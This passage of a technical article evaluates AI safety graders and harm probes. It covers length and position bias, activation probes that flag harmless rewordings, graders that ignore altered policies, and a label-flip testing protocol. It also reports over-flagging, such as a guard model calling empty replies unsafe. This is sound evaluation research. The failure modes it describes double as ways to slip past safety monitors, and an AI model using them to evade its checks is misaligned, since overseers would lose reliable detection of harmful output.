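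One bias can hide another. Suppose a grader's preference for length favours the worse answer by 0.4 in log-odds, and its preference for the first slot is 1.0. The better answer's log-odds are −0.4 + 1.0 = 0.6 when it comes first, so it wins, and −0.4 − 1.0 = −1.4 when it comes second, so it loses. With a single random order, the grader is right half the time by chance. Averaging the log-odds over both orders cancels the slot preference and leaves −0.4, so the grader is always wrong. If the content had favoured the better answer by 0.4 instead, averaging would have taken the grader from right half the time to always right.

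Order averaging makes a grader follow its preference between two responses more consistently, which improves accuracy if that preference is usually right on close pairs. It evidently was on the PKU safety set, where accuracy rose from 0.564 to 0.608. This is good evidence that the correction can help with safety comparisons, though the averaged verdicts still disagreed with the labels on about 39% of pairs.

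Removing a length preference can also leave accuracy unchanged. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in each grader's activations that represents length and removed it while the grader was running. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, but agreement with the human labels did not change.

### What the activations add

On LLMBar, the probe reached an accuracy of 0.846, much higher than the verdicts. Much of that accuracy could come from length, because always choosing the shorter answer would reach about 0.80. The researchers therefore removed the influence of length, position and other surface features from the activations before training the probe. It still reached 0.686, compared with 0.507 when they shuffled the labels. The graders' activations apparently contain information about which answer is better that their verdicts don't reflect.

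The gain looks much smaller for safety grading. On the PKU set, the probe was about four points more accurate than order averaging. The probe scored 0.707 in a separate test of one 24-billion-parameter grader on 225 safety comparisons, while the grader's own verdicts scored 0.716. Across the eight sets, the probe's advantage over a single verdict was largest where length predicted the labels best (rank correlation 0.90). The probe had no advantage on two sets in which graders scored one answer at a time against a rubric, which is closer to how most safety graders work.

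Probes need access to the model's activations, which rules out closed graders, and human labels from the dataset being graded. A probe trained on one benchmark did not work on another without new labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram stress that finding information in the activations doesn't show that the grader used it to reach its verdict.

A probe trained to detect harm can pick up the same surface cues as a grader. Wang and colleagues trained probes that separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with more than 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On two other sets of harmful prompts, the probes caught only 0% to 43%. The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless, for example changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. Probes trained on the original harmful prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions.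 When the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions from two of the datasets, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so the original phrasing had caused many of the errors. An evaluator who replaces a grader with a probe should therefore measure the probe's stability and sensitivity too.

### A label prior or a fixed belief about harm

Some wrong verdicts come from a grader's fixed standard for which kinds of text are harmful, which it may apply even against the evaluator's policy. Others come from a label prior. The two problems look the same from the outside, because the grader keeps returning the wrong label in both cases, but they need different remedies.

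Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 graders, including three trained specifically for safety. The graders classified user prompts under an ordinary safety policy and then under two altered ones. Under the first altered policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. The second was stricter, and even neutral information about a listed topic was unsafe. The graders changed about 5% of their verdicts on 779 prompts in four languages, but following the altered policies would have required changing more than 15%. Removing the ordinary policy from the graders' prompt made almost no difference to accuracy.

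The graders could follow instructions in other circumstances. Most of them classified every item correctly under a policy that treated only mentions of ball sports as unsafe. The main exceptions were the Claude models, Tiny Aya and two of the safety-trained models, which had trouble with harmful texts that the policy allowed. Some of this resistance may be deliberate, since a guard model that accepts any new definition of harm is easier to manipulate.

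Graders also did better when told what a text meant. On 194 English prompts that used recent slang or mentioned recent events, adding an explanation raised the average F1 by 0.06, while explanations of unrelated terms had little negative effect. The graders therefore had more trouble following a different rule than interpreting the text.

An offset correction can't make a grader follow the first altered policy, because it adds the same number to every prompt's log-odds. Suppose the grader gives a prompt about self-harm log-odds of +1.5 for "unsafe" and a prompt about sex −1.5. Following the policy would require subtracting more than 1.5 from the first and adding more than 1.5 to the second. The stricter policy only requires changes from "safe" to "unsafe", so a lower threshold could help if the grader already rates neutral mentions of a listed topic as riskier than unrelated text. Alloula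 and colleagues didn't test this.

How strict a grader is compared with others can also vary by topic. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), graders largely agreed about violence, but a Claude Haiku model rated most answers in one category unsafe because it treated advice from models in regulated fields as unsafe. An offset large enough to correct those ratings would also make the grader more lenient about violence.

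Renaming the classes worked better. Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but called the classes 1 and 2 and removed every reference to safety. The graders then changed more than twice as many verdicts under the altered policies, though still fewer than they should have. The new names hardly changed results under the ordinary policy, where a simple preference for the word "safe" or "unsafe" should also have had an effect. This suggests that the old names mattered mainly because they triggered the graders' own concept of safety.

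*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports that graders did respond to a change in policy. When a strict policy was replaced with a lenient one that covered the same risks, five graders changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts on records of what AI agents had done, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe". But the new policy was more lenient about everything, so graders could follow it by moving their threshold, whereas Alloula and colleagues' first altered policy required graders to treat particular topics differently. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 70.5% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 32% under the same two policies, so it is unlikely that both changed the right ones.

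Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that each rewrite kept its meaning. The most disruptive rewrite moved the exceptions to the front. It changed DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts 9.1 percentage points more often than repeating the same prompt did. For the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it changed verdicts no more often than repeating the prompt, which changed about 6% of them.

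### Testing both conditions

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an openly licensed tool, built by the research institute RAND, that tests graders for both stability and sensitivity. A language model rewrites replies from a test set. Some rewrites change only the layout, wording or length, while a "label flip" changes the reply so that the correct verdict reverses. People can accept, edit or reject each rewrite before it goes to the grader. The tool also repeats identical requests to measure noise.

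In RAND's first trial, four graders gave the expected verdict on an average of 63% of label flips from HarmBench and 50% from FORTRESS, a benchmark of misuse that threatens national security and public safety. These are poor results for a choice between two verdicts, but each test used only about ten replies. If a single grader gets five out of ten right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 80%.

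The tool's scores also need careful reading, because they show how often the verdict matches the expected label. A grader that wrongly calls a reply safe, and calls its paraphrase safe too, fails the paraphrase test even though it is perfectly stable. Evaluators should therefore record the verdict on the original as well. With that addition, the tool is a reasonable basis for testing a corrected safety grader:

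1. **Fix the whole set-up.** This includes the model, the prompt, the policy, the threshold and the correction, because changing the prompt alone can move the measured rate of harm considerably. Grade the same replies several times to measure noise.
2. **Collect real replies from the tested models.** Include harmless replies to harmful requests. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 called 45% of empty replies unsafe and flagged some refusals just because they named the dangerous topic.
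3. **Make edits that preserve harm.** Reword the reply, change its layout, or add or remove an opening courtesy. For a prompted grader, also rewrite the policy without changing its meaning.
4. **Make small edits that change harm.** Remove the quantity or step that makes a set of instructions usable, and put something harmless of similar length in its place. Keep the opening and tone the same, so that the grader can't rely on them.
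5. **Have people check every pair without knowing which version is the original.** Keep only the pairs on which they agree.
6. **Run the grader with and without the correction.** Report stability and sensitivity separately, for each type of harm and each kind of edit.

Removing a dangerous detail is usually easier than adding one. In RAND's trial with transcripts of agents' actions, people had to revise 14 of the 16 transcripts meant to contain violations, mainly because the model that wrote them had safety restrictions.

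The best measure of sensitivity counts a pair as correct only if the grader calls the harmful version unsafe and the harmless version safe. Chen and colleagues count any change of verdict, so a grader that got both versions wrong would also get credit. Weng and colleagues' summary score uses the direction of verdict changes between a strict and a lenient policy but not their number, so a grader that changed one verdict in 200 would get full marks for direction if that change went the right way.

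About 100 pairs of each kind would give a margin of error of at most ten percentage points for each overall score. That is enough to detect a grader that almost never reacts to harm, but not to compare two good graders or to report each type of harm separately. If the correction changes the threshold, the evaluator should also try several thresholds on the uncorrected grader. The correction has made the grader better at detecting harm if it gives higher sensitivity than the uncorrected grader at the same stability, but not if another threshold would have achieved the same result.
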